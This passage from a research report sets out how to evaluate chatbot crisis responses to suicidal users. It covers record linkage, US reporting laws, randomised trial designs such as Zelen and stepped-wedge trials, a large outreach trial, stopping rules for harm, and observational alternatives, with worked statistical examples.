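If the company assigns responses by account, someone with two accounts may receive both responses, which makes the groups more alike and any difference in their outcomes harder to detect. Researchers may also count that person's suicide attempt twice. If a family shares an account, researchers could attribute one person's messages to another.

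### Matching users to deaths and hospital visits

Record linkage means matching a person's data in one source to their entries in another, such as a death register. It works best when the organisation running a programme already knows who its members are. The American outreach trial took place in health systems that routinely matched their membership lists to state death records, according to its protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*.

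To identify nonfatal suicide attempts, the researchers searched medical records and insurance claims for diagnoses of definite or possible self-inflicted injury or poisoning, and for any other injury or poisoning recorded alongside suicidal ideation. They needed the claims because people sometimes went to hospitals outside their own health system. The researchers therefore enrolled only people with the system's insurance and stopped following anyone who left it.

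Earlier checks against full medical notes had shown that these diagnoses usually meant self-injury with suicidal intent. But American health care then moved to a new set of diagnostic codes, and the researchers had to plan new checks. A study that spans such a change could show a jump in recorded attempts caused only by the new codes.

A chatbot company usually knows much less about its users. It may have an email address, a phone number and the name on a payment card, while a death register typically identifies people by their full name and date of birth. The company would have to ask participants for the missing details, and some would refuse or give false ones.

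Two organisations can match their records without exchanging names by using a hash function, which turns text into a code of fixed length. The same name and date of birth always produce the same code, so matching codes suggest the same person. Hashing alone gives weak protection, because a computer can hash billions of plausible combinations of name and date of birth and look for matches. The company and the register should add a secret key to each entry before hashing it, and keep that key from whoever compares the codes.

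Hashing also makes matching more sensitive to small errors, because similar names such as "Catherine" and "Katherine" produce completely different codes. Standardising spelling before hashing helps, as does hashing several combinations of details, such as surname with date of birth and phone number with postcode. Looser rules find more true matches but also link more people to a stranger's record.

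When an outcome is as rare as suicide, it is usually better to miss some deaths than to accept doubtful matches. In the earlier example of two groups of one million users, 140 people died by suicide after the old response and 112 after the new one. Suppose that linkage finds 90% of these deaths in both groups. That leaves fewer deaths to analyse but doesn't change the hazard ratio of 0.8. If linkage also matches one user in 10,000 to someone else's suicide, each group gains 100 false deaths, bringing the totals to 226 and 201 and the ratio to 0.89. The trial would then need about 2,200 linked deaths to detect the difference, compared with 630 without the false matches.

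Even perfect matching finds only the outcomes that officials and doctors recorded. Death registers list some suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent. Establishing a cause of death can also take months, and by then the company may have replaced the model several times. The results would apply to a model no longer in use, which is another reason to log exactly what each user saw.

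A chatbot's reply can affect whether someone goes to hospital after an attempt, which can bias comparisons based on hospital records. Suppose there are 300 attempts among people who got the old reply and 300 among people who got the new one. If 60% of the attempts in the first group and 70% in the second lead to hospital treatment, the records will show 180 and 210 attempts. The new reply will seem to increase attempts by 17%, although it only led more people to get treatment. Data on deaths are much less vulnerable to this error because registers record deaths whether or not the person sought care.

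### The cost of incomplete records

A trial needs more person-years of follow-up when its records miss some events, even if they miss the same share in both groups. If the records capture a share c of all events, the trial needs 1/c times as many person-years to record the same number. For example, capturing 60% of events multiplies the requirement by 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

By the earlier calculation, a trial needs 630 events to detect a 20% reduction in attempts, or 21,000 person-years at an assumed rate of 3% a year. If linked records capture 60% of attempts, the recorded rate falls to 1.8% and the trial needs 35,000 person-years. That means following 140,000 flagged users for three months instead of 84,000. If we also assume that only 30% of flagged users agree to linkage and give usable details, the company would have to approach about 467,000.

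The outreach trial enrolled only insured members, which makes outcome capture more complete but leaves out people without insurance. A chatbot company that did the same would get a more reliable answer about a narrower group of users.

### Surveys as a second source

In a survey, people can report suicidal thoughts, which insurance claims and death registers rarely show, and attempts that never reached a hospital. Surveys also give results within days. But they miss people who have died and many others who don't respond. In the Koko trial, 50.6% of nonrespondents had met the criteria for high risk, compared with 45.8% of respondents.

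Linkage still works after people stop answering messages, but it requires them to reveal who they are. A user who would answer an anonymous questionnaire may refuse to give a name and date of birth. Surveys and linkage therefore miss different people, which is a good reason to use both.

Using both also helps researchers estimate how many attempts they have missed. Suppose hospital records show 60 attempts in one group, a survey finds 41, and 25 of these appear in both sources. Together they have found 76. If appearing in one source makes someone neither more nor less likely to appear in the other, the total is about:

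60 × 41 / 25 = 98

That assumption may fail because someone recovering from a serious attempt may be less likely to answer a survey. The overlap between the sources would then be too small and the estimate too high. Researchers should still make the calculation separately for each reply, because it could show that attempts are easier to find after one reply than after another.

### Who could hold the data

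The simplest arrangement is for the chatbot company to obtain outcome records and analyse them itself. It would then learn which of its users had attempted suicide, and it would have a financial interest in the results. If the company instead gave chat logs to a hospital or insurer, that organisation could learn what its patients or customers had told the chatbot.

According to Saltz and Leibowicz, participants in Partnership on AI's March 2026 workshop suggested that a trusted third party hold sensitive data about users' conversations and make it available to researchers, so that no single AI company controlled access. The workshop included Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, mental health organisations and people who had lived through suicidal crises. Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* argued that companies' own checks cannot replace independent evaluation.

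The proposal is only an outline, but such a body could link records in four steps:

1. The company gives each participant a random study number. It sends the third party hashed identity details and the log entries under that number, without names or conversation text.
2. Death registers and hospitals hash their own identity details with the same secret key, and send the codes with dates and causes.
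3. The third party matches the codes, then deletes them and keeps only the study numbers.
4. Researchers analyse the combined data on the third party's computers. Staff check every table before it leaves, because a count of one or two could identify somebody.

Although the company would never learn who had died and the registers would never receive what anyone wrote, the third party would hold a file linking signs of suicidal thinking to deaths and hospital visits. Even without names, a rare combination of dates and events could identify someone, and a court might order the file's release. Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbots currently lack privacy protections equivalent to the American law on medical records. The third party would need its own legal protection before people could reasonably trust it.

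Such a body would also depend on companies agreeing to take part. In a later summary, Partnership on AI still said that the infrastructure for coordinated action did not exist.

### What the law requires companies to report

American states have begun to require figures on crisis responses, though none of the main laws requires data on outcomes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting July 1, 2027. The law defines these chatbots broadly, as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The report must give the number of crisis referral notifications issued in the previous calendar year and the company's protocols for responding to suicidal ideation. It may not include anything that identifies users.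 The office must publish data from the report.

SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't specify which methods qualify or make operators report the measurements. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and to submit to independent audits.

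Oregon and Washington chose public disclosure. Both states' laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026). Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* says Oregon also requires companies to explain how clinical best practice guides the conversation when a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. New York's law has been in force since November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) lists detection and referral among the law's duties, but not reporting.

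| State | Figure required | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Crisis referral notifications in the previous calendar year | Report to the state, which publishes the data |
| Oregon | Crisis referrals in the previous year | Company's website, by December 31 |
| Washington | Crisis referral notifications in the previous calendar year | Company's website and apps |
| New York | None | Not applicable |

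These figures may not be comparable. Oregon's definition of a companion chatbot is narrower than California's or Washington's, so a product could fall under one law and not another. Washington counts eating disorders as self-harm. Mondaq's *Washington’s New AI Companion Chatbot Law* adds that it is unclear whether companies must include referrals from before the law took effect.

In September 2026, California added a second law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a helpline. This is more flexible than the requirement Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’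 social media*, which was that companies would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

From July 2027, SB 1119 also requires companies to preserve some children's conversations about self-harm for at least three years. Companies must do this when they have given notice of an imminent threat, or when they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Those records could help investigators understand individual cases. But researchers can't use them to tell whether a crisis response works, because the law doesn't require companies to keep similar conversations from children who came to no harm.

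Independent auditors will examine companies' child safety measures, with the first audits due by January 2029 for chatbots already on the market. Their full reports to the Attorney General will be confidential, but companies must publish summaries. An earlier draft of the law, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised and aggregated audit data. The enacted law omits this provision, but aggregated data would not have allowed record linkage, which requires an entry for each person.

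In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Such orders collect information for a study and don't require companies to publish figures regularly.

### What a referral count can show

A referral count can show that a company rarely or never refers anyone, and a sudden change gives regulators a reason to ask why. But the count is a poor measure of how many people were at risk. If 1,000 users each send five messages about suicide, a company whose chatbot shows a notice every time will report 5,000 referrals, while one whose chatbot shows it once per user will report 1,000.

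False alarms can also make up most of the referrals a company reports. With Koko's accuracy and a base rate of 0.15%, a company that showed one notice to each flagged user would report about 20,900 referrals per million users, but only 960 would go to people with signs of suicidal planning or intent. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the total by 91%, to about 2,000, and the same 960 people would see the notice. A regulator who treated more referrals as better protection would penalise the company for this improvement.

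The count would be more informative if companies also had to report the number of different people who saw a notice, the total number of users, any changes to the classifier, and the results of reviewing random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations.

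## Randomised experiments inside a chatbot

Even with good logs and linked outcome records, comparing users who received different crisis responses can mislead, because the product may give its strongest response to the users at greatest risk. If researchers assign each user a response at random, the groups differ at first only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

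### The basic experiment

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot should ask users what makes them reluctant to contact a helpline, and clinicians consider the reply acceptable with or without the question. The company could compare the two versions in five steps:

1. Assign every adult account to one version in advance. A hash of the account number and a secret key can serve as the coin toss, because it always gives the same result for the same account.
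2. Change nothing until the crisis classifier first flags a user. Up to that point, both groups use the same model with the same instructions.
3. Start following each user at their first flag, and leave out users whom the classifier never flags.
4. Give each user the same version in every later crisis until the follow-up ends.
5. Count suicide attempts by the group the computer chose, even for users who never saw the reply, ignored it or deleted their account.

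The third step makes this a trigger-based analysis. Koko used one in its trial, randomising everyone at sign-up but analysing only the users it later flagged. Excluding the others from the analysis greatly reduces the number of users a trial needs. Suppose flagged users account for 40% of all attempts and the new version prevents a fifth of those. Attempts among all users then fall by only 8%. A trial that counted everyone's attempts would need about 4,500 attempts, compared with 630 if it counted only those by flagged users, and would need roughly three times as many users.

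The fourth step rules out randomising each conversation separately. If every conversation had an equal chance of getting either version, someone with four flagged conversations would have a seven in eight chance of receiving both, and nobody could tell which one had affected a later suicide attempt. Randomising by conversation is better suited to immediate outcomes such as clicks.

### When the reply changes who gets flagged

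The comparison is fair only if the assignment can't affect who enters the analysis. A company could easily break this rule by testing a whole new model instead of a new crisis reply. Suppose the new model asks distressed users more directly about suicidal thoughts, so more of them disclose such thoughts and the classifier flags them. The numbers below are assumed.

| | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
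| Users assigned | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged users | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Attempts among flagged users | 30 | 40 |
| Attempt rate among flagged users | 3% | 2% |
| Attempts among all assigned users | 100 | 100 |

The new model prevents no attempts, yet the rate among flagged users falls by a third because the extra 1,000 people are at lower risk. The same bias arises if researchers analyse only users who return the following week, or only those the classifier flags again.

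To compare whole models, the company could again classify only what users write before the first reply, but this would miss anyone who discloses suicidal thoughts later in the conversation. It could instead count attempts among everyone assigned to each model, which is unbiased but needs a much larger trial.

Researchers should also check that the two groups contain similar numbers of flagged users. Koko had 775 and 805, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 45% of the time. A much larger gap would suggest that the assignment had affected who was flagged. Similar numbers don't rule this out, because a reply could bring some people into the analysis while keeping others out.

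### Testing several components together

A factorial trial tests two or more parts of a reply at once. One coin toss decides whether the user gets the question about reluctance, and a second decides whether they get a short safety plan. Every user contributes to both comparisons, so one trial can test both parts with 630 attempts, while separate trials would need 1,260 in total.

This works well if each component has the same effect with or without the other. Suppose instead that they help the same people, and that four groups of equal size have these numbers of attempts:

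| | No question | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety plan | 1,000 | 800 |
| Safety plan | 800 | 800 |

Users who got the question made 1,600 attempts in total, and those who didn't made 1,800. The question therefore appears to prevent 11% of attempts, and so does the safety plan. The company might keep both, although either one alone would prevent 20% of attempts and adding the other would prevent no more.

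Detecting such an interaction takes about four times as many events as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Researchers have to estimate the question's effect separately with and without the plan, using half the events each time, and the difference between the two estimates includes the errors of both. Clinicians would also need to approve every version of the reply. Three components produce eight versions, and the one with all three may be too long for someone in acute distress.

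### Rolling out region by region

Some responses, such as an agreement with a national helpline to expand its staff and accept chats directly from the product, can't easily differ between neighbours. A company could introduce such a response region by region, in random order, which researchers call a stepped-wedge trial. The study of counsellor training at American crisis centres in an earlier section had a similar design. Every region eventually receives the response, which may make the trial easier to accept.

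The main difficulty is that more regions have the new response in later months, so a seasonal fall in suicide or a better model could be mistaken for a benefit of the new response. Researchers therefore have to compare regions that have the new response with regions that don't yet have it in the same month. Near the end of the rollout, few regions without it are left for comparison.

As with the villages in the Gujarat trial, similar outcomes within each region also increase the number of people needed. In a simple comparison of regions, it grows by a factor of:

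1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people in each region, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 10,000 flagged users per region, a correlation of only 0.0001 doubles the number of people the trial needs. Common outcomes are easier to study this way. For example, *Effectiveness of a Suicide Prevention Module for Adults*, a stepped-wedge trial in addiction treatment programmes, found improvements in attitudes, help-seeking and knowledge about suicide.

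### Randomising an invitation

A company can't make users name a trusted contact, but it can randomly choose whom to invite to do so, which is called an encouragement design. Suppose it invites 100,000 flagged users and doesn't invite another 100,000. In the invited group, 13% set up a contact and 730 people attempt suicide within three months. In the other group, 3% set one up anyway and 750 attempt suicide.

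The invitation lowered the risk of an attempt by 0.02 percentage points. If it worked only by persuading people to set up a contact, and put nobody off doing so, the effect on the people it persuaded was:

(0.73% − 0.75%) / (13% − 3%) = −0.2 percentage points

The division can't make up for low take-up. With counts of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the invitation's effect runs from 95 fewer attempts to 55 more. Among the 10,000 people who accepted because of it, that range corresponds to anything from a reduction of almost one percentage point to an increase of about half a point.

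The result also applies only to people who set up a contact because of this invitation. Simon, Shortreed and DeBar (2021), in *Zelen design clinical trials*, warn against applying such estimates to people who decline, or to those who would have taken up the offer anyway. A different invitation might persuade different people. The invitation itself could also affect users, since some may feel supported by it and others offended.

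### A trial of outreach to 18,882 patients

The closest large precedent is the American outreach trial described earlier, in which Gregory Simon and colleagues tested two programmes for adult outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts. They published the protocol in 2016 and the results in JAMA in 2022, as *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*.

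They used a version of a design that the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed in 1979. In an ordinary trial, people agree to take part before researchers randomise them, but in Zelen's design randomisation comes first. When researchers compare a new treatment with usual care, they tell only the people assigned to the new treatment about it, and those people can accept or refuse. The others continue with usual care and usually never learn of the trial. If researchers compare two new treatments, they tell each person only about the one assigned to them, and that person decides whether to accept it.

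This avoids disappointing people who would have liked the new treatment, since disappointment could affect their outcomes. It also tests the programme on everyone a health system would offer it to, including people who would never volunteer for research. A later section covers when researchers may do this without asking first.

Each week, a computer searched for adults who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of the past 14 days, and immediately assigned each to one of three groups:

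- **Usual care.** The researchers never contacted this group.
- **Care management.** A clinician sent regular messages with questions about suicide risk and recommended follow-up care. For example, someone with a specific current plan would be advised to see a mental health specialist within two business days.
- **Skills training.** An online programme taught four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy: mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, acting against an emotional urge, and paced breathing. A coach sent encouragement and reminders.

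People in the second and third groups received up to three rounds of invitations, and both programmes lasted up to a year. Everyone could still use their usual care. Outcomes came from the linked records described in the previous section. The records did not always show whether a person had intended to die, so the endpoint included both suicide attempts and self-harm without that intent.

The researchers randomised 18,882 people and analysed the 18,644 who had any follow-up. Over 18 months, 540 people harmed themselves, 45 of whom died. The confidence intervals are 97.5% rather than 95% because the trial made two main comparisons.

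| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People analysed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| People with self-harm | 162 | 172 | 206 |
| Risk over 18 months | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Hazard ratio, any self-harm | – | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |
| Hazard ratio, death or hospitalisation | – | 1.03 (0.71 to 1.51) | 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91) |

The risk for usual care comes from Rethinking Clinical Trials' *UH3 Project*. The JAMA abstract gives 3.27%, but that looks like a copying error because it doesn't match the number of events.

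The interval for care management rules out the 25% reduction the researchers had planned to detect. Skills training raised the risk of self-harm by an estimated 29%, or about one extra person harming themselves for every 120 offered the programme.

### Whether the skills programme did harm

Some of the increase may be chance, because the interval begins just above 1. Only 39% of people offered skills training engaged with it. If the whole increase came from them, and their risk would otherwise have been average, the programme must have raised their risk by about 75%, which would be a surprisingly large effect for videos and messages.

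Biased records could also explain the estimated increase. The programme might have made people more likely to go to hospital after harming themselves, or to tell a doctor that an injury was deliberate. To check this, the researchers looked separately at self-harm that led to death or hospitalisation, where people have less choice about seeking care. The estimated increase was just as large, but statistically uncertain because there were fewer events. This makes it less likely that biased records explain the whole increase, but doesn't rule that out. When the researchers broadened the definition of self-harm to include injuries and poisonings not originally recorded as such, the hazard ratio was 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41).

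Engagement also fell quickly. *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* (Simon and Shortreed, 2021) reports that about 12% of the people offered skills training were still engaged after three months, and only 2% after nine. In both programmes, people who actively declined had the lowest risk of self-harm, and those who started but stopped within three months had the highest. People whose lives were getting worse may have been more likely to stop, so this doesn't show that stopping caused harm. Researchers must count outcomes by the group people were originally assigned to, because comparing people who refused a programme with people who tried it would have made even a harmless programme look dangerous.

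The trial doesn't show that dialectical behaviour therapy is harmful. The full treatment involves months of individual and group therapy, while this programme taught four skills online with no group sessions. Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon, in an editorial quoted in Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022), suggested that the delivery may have failed rather than the treatments themselves. SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* adds that everyone in the trial had access to specialist care, so the programmes might have done better where people had little other help.

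Chatbot users often have less help available, but the result should still worry developers. Experts designed the skills programme with people who had been suicidal, and its skills came from an effective therapy. A panel of clinicians would probably have approved its content. A chatbot that suggests paced breathing offers something similar but much shorter, usually at a moment of greater distress. The trial doesn't establish whether such a suggestion helps or harms, but it shows that expert approval is weak evidence of its safety.

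Other low-intensity programmes have also had disappointing results. *Randomised controlled trial of a brief theory-based online intervention to reduce self-harm* (Keyworth, Leather and colleagues, 2025) randomised 1,040 British adults who had harmed themselves at some time. One group planned for situations in which they might be tempted to self-harm, and the other planned to exercise more. Six months later, the groups did not differ significantly in self-injury, suicidal ideation or attempts. About a quarter of the participants had not answered the second survey, and the researchers assumed that their answers hadn't changed, which would tend to hide any effect, good or bad.

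An average can also hide opposite effects in different groups. *Brief interventions for suicidal ideation in primary care* describes a trial by Bennewith and colleagues in which the treated group had slightly more repeat self-harm overall. With treatment, the odds of repeat self-harm were 43% lower among people with a history of self-harm but 32% higher among those without one. Subgroup results are often unreliable, but researchers running a chatbot trial should check for this difference because the chatbot's users would include both groups.

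### Stopping a trial that is doing harm

An independent board should examine the results while a trial is running and stop it if one response appears harmful. Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If two replies are equally good and the board applies an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points, it has about a 14% chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once.

Stricter thresholds correct for this. For two groups of equal size, a simple test statistic is:

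z = (attempts after new reply − attempts after old reply) / √(total attempts)

The table shows one possible set of stopping rules for a trial designed to record 630 attempts. The benefit rule uses the O'Brien–Fleming method, which requires very strong evidence at early checks. The harm rule uses Pocock's method, which applies the same threshold for z (here 2.12) at every check. If the replies are equally good, the harm rule has about a 5% chance of stopping the trial by mistake.

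| Attempts so far | Stop for benefit if the new reply has at least this many fewer | Stop for harm if it has at least this many more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 126 | 52 | 24 |
| 252 | 52 | 34 |
| 378 | 52 | 42 |
| 504 | 52 | 48 |
| 630 | 52 | 54 |

The first check would detect the harm about 96% of the time if the new reply doubled the rate of attempts, but only about 20% of the time if it raised the rate by a quarter. The new reply may therefore still be doing harm even if the trial passes its early checks.

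Simon, Shortreed and colleagues argue that trials like theirs should be quicker to stop for harm than for benefit (*Principles and procedures for data and safety monitoring in pragmatic clinical trials*, 2019). Their outreach trial had no rule for stopping early for benefit, because stopping would have returned everyone to usual care and a health system might need the full results before deciding whether to pay for a programme. A chatbot company could adopt a better reply at once, so it has a stronger reason to include one.

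The outreach trial's safety checks left out people who had actively refused a programme, because the ethics board did not allow their outcomes to be included. These people turned out to have the lowest risk, so leaving them out made both programmes look worse. For example, suppose each group has 6,000 people with an average risk of 3%, and the programme has no effect. If the 1,200 who refuse it have a risk of 1%, the remaining 4,800 have a risk of 3.5%, and the programme appears to raise the risk by 17%.

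At the final safety check in 2019, the results crossed the warning threshold. After programmers added the people who had refused, the results fell back below the threshold and the board let the trial continue. But the final analysis showed more self-harm with skills training. Simon and Shortreed concluded that safety checks should include everyone a trial randomises.

Reports to staff are also a poor basis for safety checks. In the outreach trial, staff had regular contact with the care management group and none with the usual care group, so they would have heard about more of the attempts in the care management group. A chatbot company that counted attempts mentioned in later conversations would have the same problem if one of the replies it tested led more users to keep talking.

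Hospital and death records avoid this bias but can arrive months late. A trial in a large chatbot could enrol all its participants within a week, long before the first outcome appeared in the records, so it should enrol people gradually. Stopping a harmful reply after enrolment ends would still protect users in later crises.

### Model updates and other chatbots

Chatbot companies update their models often, and they can't postpone an urgent safety fix for a trial. The trial can continue without delaying updates if each one reaches both groups on the same day. Researchers can then compare the groups fairly within each period between updates and combine the results. But if one group gets an update first, the trial is partly comparing two models.

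A model update can also remove the difference between the groups. Suppose the trial compares replies with and without a question about reluctance, and halfway through, a new model starts asking the question in both groups. If the question reduced attempts by 20% before the update, the average reduction over the whole trial would be about 10%, and detecting it would take about 2,800 attempts instead of 630. The company should keep sampling replies from both groups to check that they still differ.

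Someone who dislikes one chatbot's reply may also continue the conversation with another and get a different response. Researchers should keep that person in the group they were assigned to, because driving users away is one of the reply's effects. Linked health and death records would still show what happened to them.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

Several recent randomised trials have tested mental health chatbots, mostly as treatments for depression and anxiety. Dartmouth researchers published the best-known trial, of their chatbot Therabot, in March 2025. They gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or eating problems access to Therabot and put 104 others on a waiting list. After eight weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. Symptoms improved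 more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group.

The trial's registration entry, reproduced in Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression Anxiety and Eating Disorders*, excluded people who were being treated for active suicidality. As worded, this would still admit someone with untreated suicidal thoughts. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. The results therefore describe Therabot under staff supervision. People on the waiting list had no conversations for staff to read, so there is no equivalent count to compare with the 15 interventions.

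The trial was also far too small to study suicide attempts. Even if 3% of Therabot users attempted suicide each year, we would expect only about 0.5 attempts among 106 people in eight weeks.

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to a therapy app, ChatGPT or no treatment for three weeks. Compared with no treatment, the app and ChatGPT improved scores on one depression questionnaire by similar amounts (0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations), but neither made a significant difference on a second depression scale. The researchers excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, partly to reduce the risk of distress, and reported no adverse events. They left crisis responses to ChatGPT's own safety systems, so the trial did not compare different crisis responses. ChatGPT also switched some users to a smaller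 model when they reached a message limit.

Other studies have excluded people at risk more explicitly. *Anna vs. Judith*, a comparison of two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety, excluded people with suicidal plans or intent and anyone who had attempted suicide in the previous three months. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, which combined results from many chatbot trials, also excluded people at risk of suicide. These exclusions protect participants, but they leave little evidence about the people for whom a crisis response matters most.

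Researchers can include suicidal people in online trials. Van Spijker and colleagues' Australian trial of a web programme for suicidal thoughts enrolled 418 people and excluded only those with a psychotic disorder or a suicide attempt in the past month. Participants first had to contact a telephone counselling service, which gave them a code that kept them anonymous to the researchers. Only 446 of the 995 people who consented did so, which shows that a safety procedure can greatly change who takes part. During the study, 23 people reported a suicide attempt, 12 in the programme group and 11 in the comparison group. The researchers could not verify these attempts or find out whether anyone had died.

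*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of chatbots and suicide. Only one reported results from a randomised trial, a pilot in which a specialised chatbot for emergency departments improved the care patients received. Koko's 2017 trial may still be the closest example of a randomised test of crisis responses to people who are using a product for something else.

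### A feasible trial

A good first trial would compare repeating a referral after a user refuses it with dropping the referral and asking about the user's safety, the two approaches chatbots took in the simulations described earlier. A company could randomise adults between these approaches while showing both groups a helpline banner. In either group, the chatbot could urge users to get emergency help if they describe immediate danger.

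Users would join a research group well before any crisis and provide the details needed to link their records. *The adapted Zelen was a feasible design to trial exercise* describes a similar first stage, in which cancer survivors agreed to join a general study before researchers randomised them. Those assigned to the exercise programme then consented again. A chatbot can't reasonably ask for a second consent in the middle of a crisis, so the first consent form would need to explain that the chatbot's replies may vary.

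Users would enter the analysis when they first refused a referral in a flagged conversation. Both groups would receive the same replies until then, so the assignment could not affect who refused. The main endpoint would be the first self-harm recorded by a hospital, or death by suicide, within six months.

If 3% of these users attempt suicide in a year and the records capture 60% of attempts, the trial needs about 70,000 people to reach 630 events. If 5 million adults join the research group, 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, and half of those refuse a referral, the trial would enrol enough people in about 19 weeks. It would take longer if many of the same people appear week after week. Because the 3% is a guess, the researchers should continue the trial until they have recorded 630 events. They should also ask 5,000 randomly chosen participants about suicidal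 thoughts a week after entry, which would help show whether a change in such thoughts predicts a change in self-harm.

If the two approaches are equally good, the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio would typically run from 0.86 to 1.17, so the company could be fairly sure that neither was much worse than the other. The effect on deaths would remain uncertain. At an assumed rate of 0.3% a year, about 105 participants would die by suicide, and the experiment could reliably detect a difference only if one approach reduced deaths by about 42% or more.

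## What can be learned without random assignment

If a company doesn't randomise its crisis response, the people who receive it tend to be those most at risk, so a helpful response can look harmful.

Suppose a chatbot flags 10,000 severe cases and 10,000 mild ones. Without a banner, 1% of the severe cases and 0.2% of the mild ones would attempt suicide within three months. The banner cuts both risks by a fifth, and the chatbot shows it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. All these numbers are assumed.

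| | Users with banner | Attempts | Users without banner | Attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe cases | 8,000 | 64 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Mild cases | 2,000 | 3.2 | 8,000 | 16 |
| All | 10,000 | 67.2 | 10,000 | 36 |
| Attempt rate | | 0.67% | | 0.36% |

The banner prevented about 17 attempts, yet people who saw it attempted suicide almost twice as often as people who didn't. The reason is confounding by severity, meaning that more severely ill people were more likely both to see the banner and to attempt suicide.

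Comparing severe cases with each other, and mild cases with each other, recovers the true reduction of a fifth, but only if researchers can measure severity well. If their measure randomly puts one person in five in the wrong category, the banner still appears to raise the attempt rate by 47% after this adjustment, compared with 87% before it.

Comparing chatbot users with non-users has the same problem, and researchers know little about how the two groups differ. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) wrote that it was unknown what share of people intend to turn to a chatbot with suicidal thoughts, or which traits go with that intention. Their study had 58 participants.

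### Users near a classifier's threshold

Many banners appear when a classifier's score passes a fixed cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.70, people who score 0.69 and 0.71 should be at nearly the same risk, but only those who score 0.71 see the banner. A regression discontinuity design fits a line to the attempt rates on each side of the cut-off and measures the gap between the lines at that point.

This assumes that without the banner, the attempt rate would change smoothly across the cut-off. The assumption fails if the same cut-off also triggers something else, such as a switch to another model, because the jump then reflects both changes. Repeated scoring can also make the banner's effect look smaller, because someone who scores 0.69 on Monday may score 0.75 on Tuesday and see the banner after all. If half the people just below the cut-off do this, a true reduction of 20% looks like 11%, and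 detecting it takes more than three times as many attempts.

The design needs many attempts even without that complication. If scores are evenly spread around the cut-off, the estimate is only as precise as one from a randomised trial a quarter of the size. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about 2,500 attempts instead of the 630 needed in a randomised trial, all by people who scored near the cut-off. The result would apply only to those borderline users, so it wouldn't show whether the banner helps someone who scores 0.99. The design is still probably the most credible alternative to randomisation, because the company knows exactly what decided who saw the banner.

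### Before and after a model update

An interrupted time series projects the earlier trend in attempts past the update and assumes that this trend would have continued without the update. Patel and colleagues used this method to study suicides after the 988 launch.

Chance is often a minor problem when comparing self-harm before and after a change in a chatbot's crisis responses. With 400 recorded attempts a month, a year of data before the change and a year after would easily be enough to detect a 10% fall. But that fall could come from the season, an influx of lower-risk users or a change in how hospitals record self-harm. Companies may also change their crisis responses just after a run of bad cases, when the numbers would probably have fallen anyway.

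*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) shows how the people in the data can change too. It compared users' online posts from about a month before and after the companion app Replika removed erotic role play. The researchers examined 100 posts for references to mental health, and in 32 of them the writers blamed their struggles on changes to their Replika. But the number of posts rose from 93 a day to 374, so many of the people posting afterwards may not have posted before, and upset users had more reason to post. For a broader set of emotions, the researchers repeated the comparison around a different update, which helps separate the effect of one change from the reaction to any update.

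### Releases that reach countries at different times

Companies often release a feature in some countries before others. Researchers can then subtract the change in countries still waiting for it from the change in countries that have it:

effect = (after − before, with the feature) − (after − before, without it)

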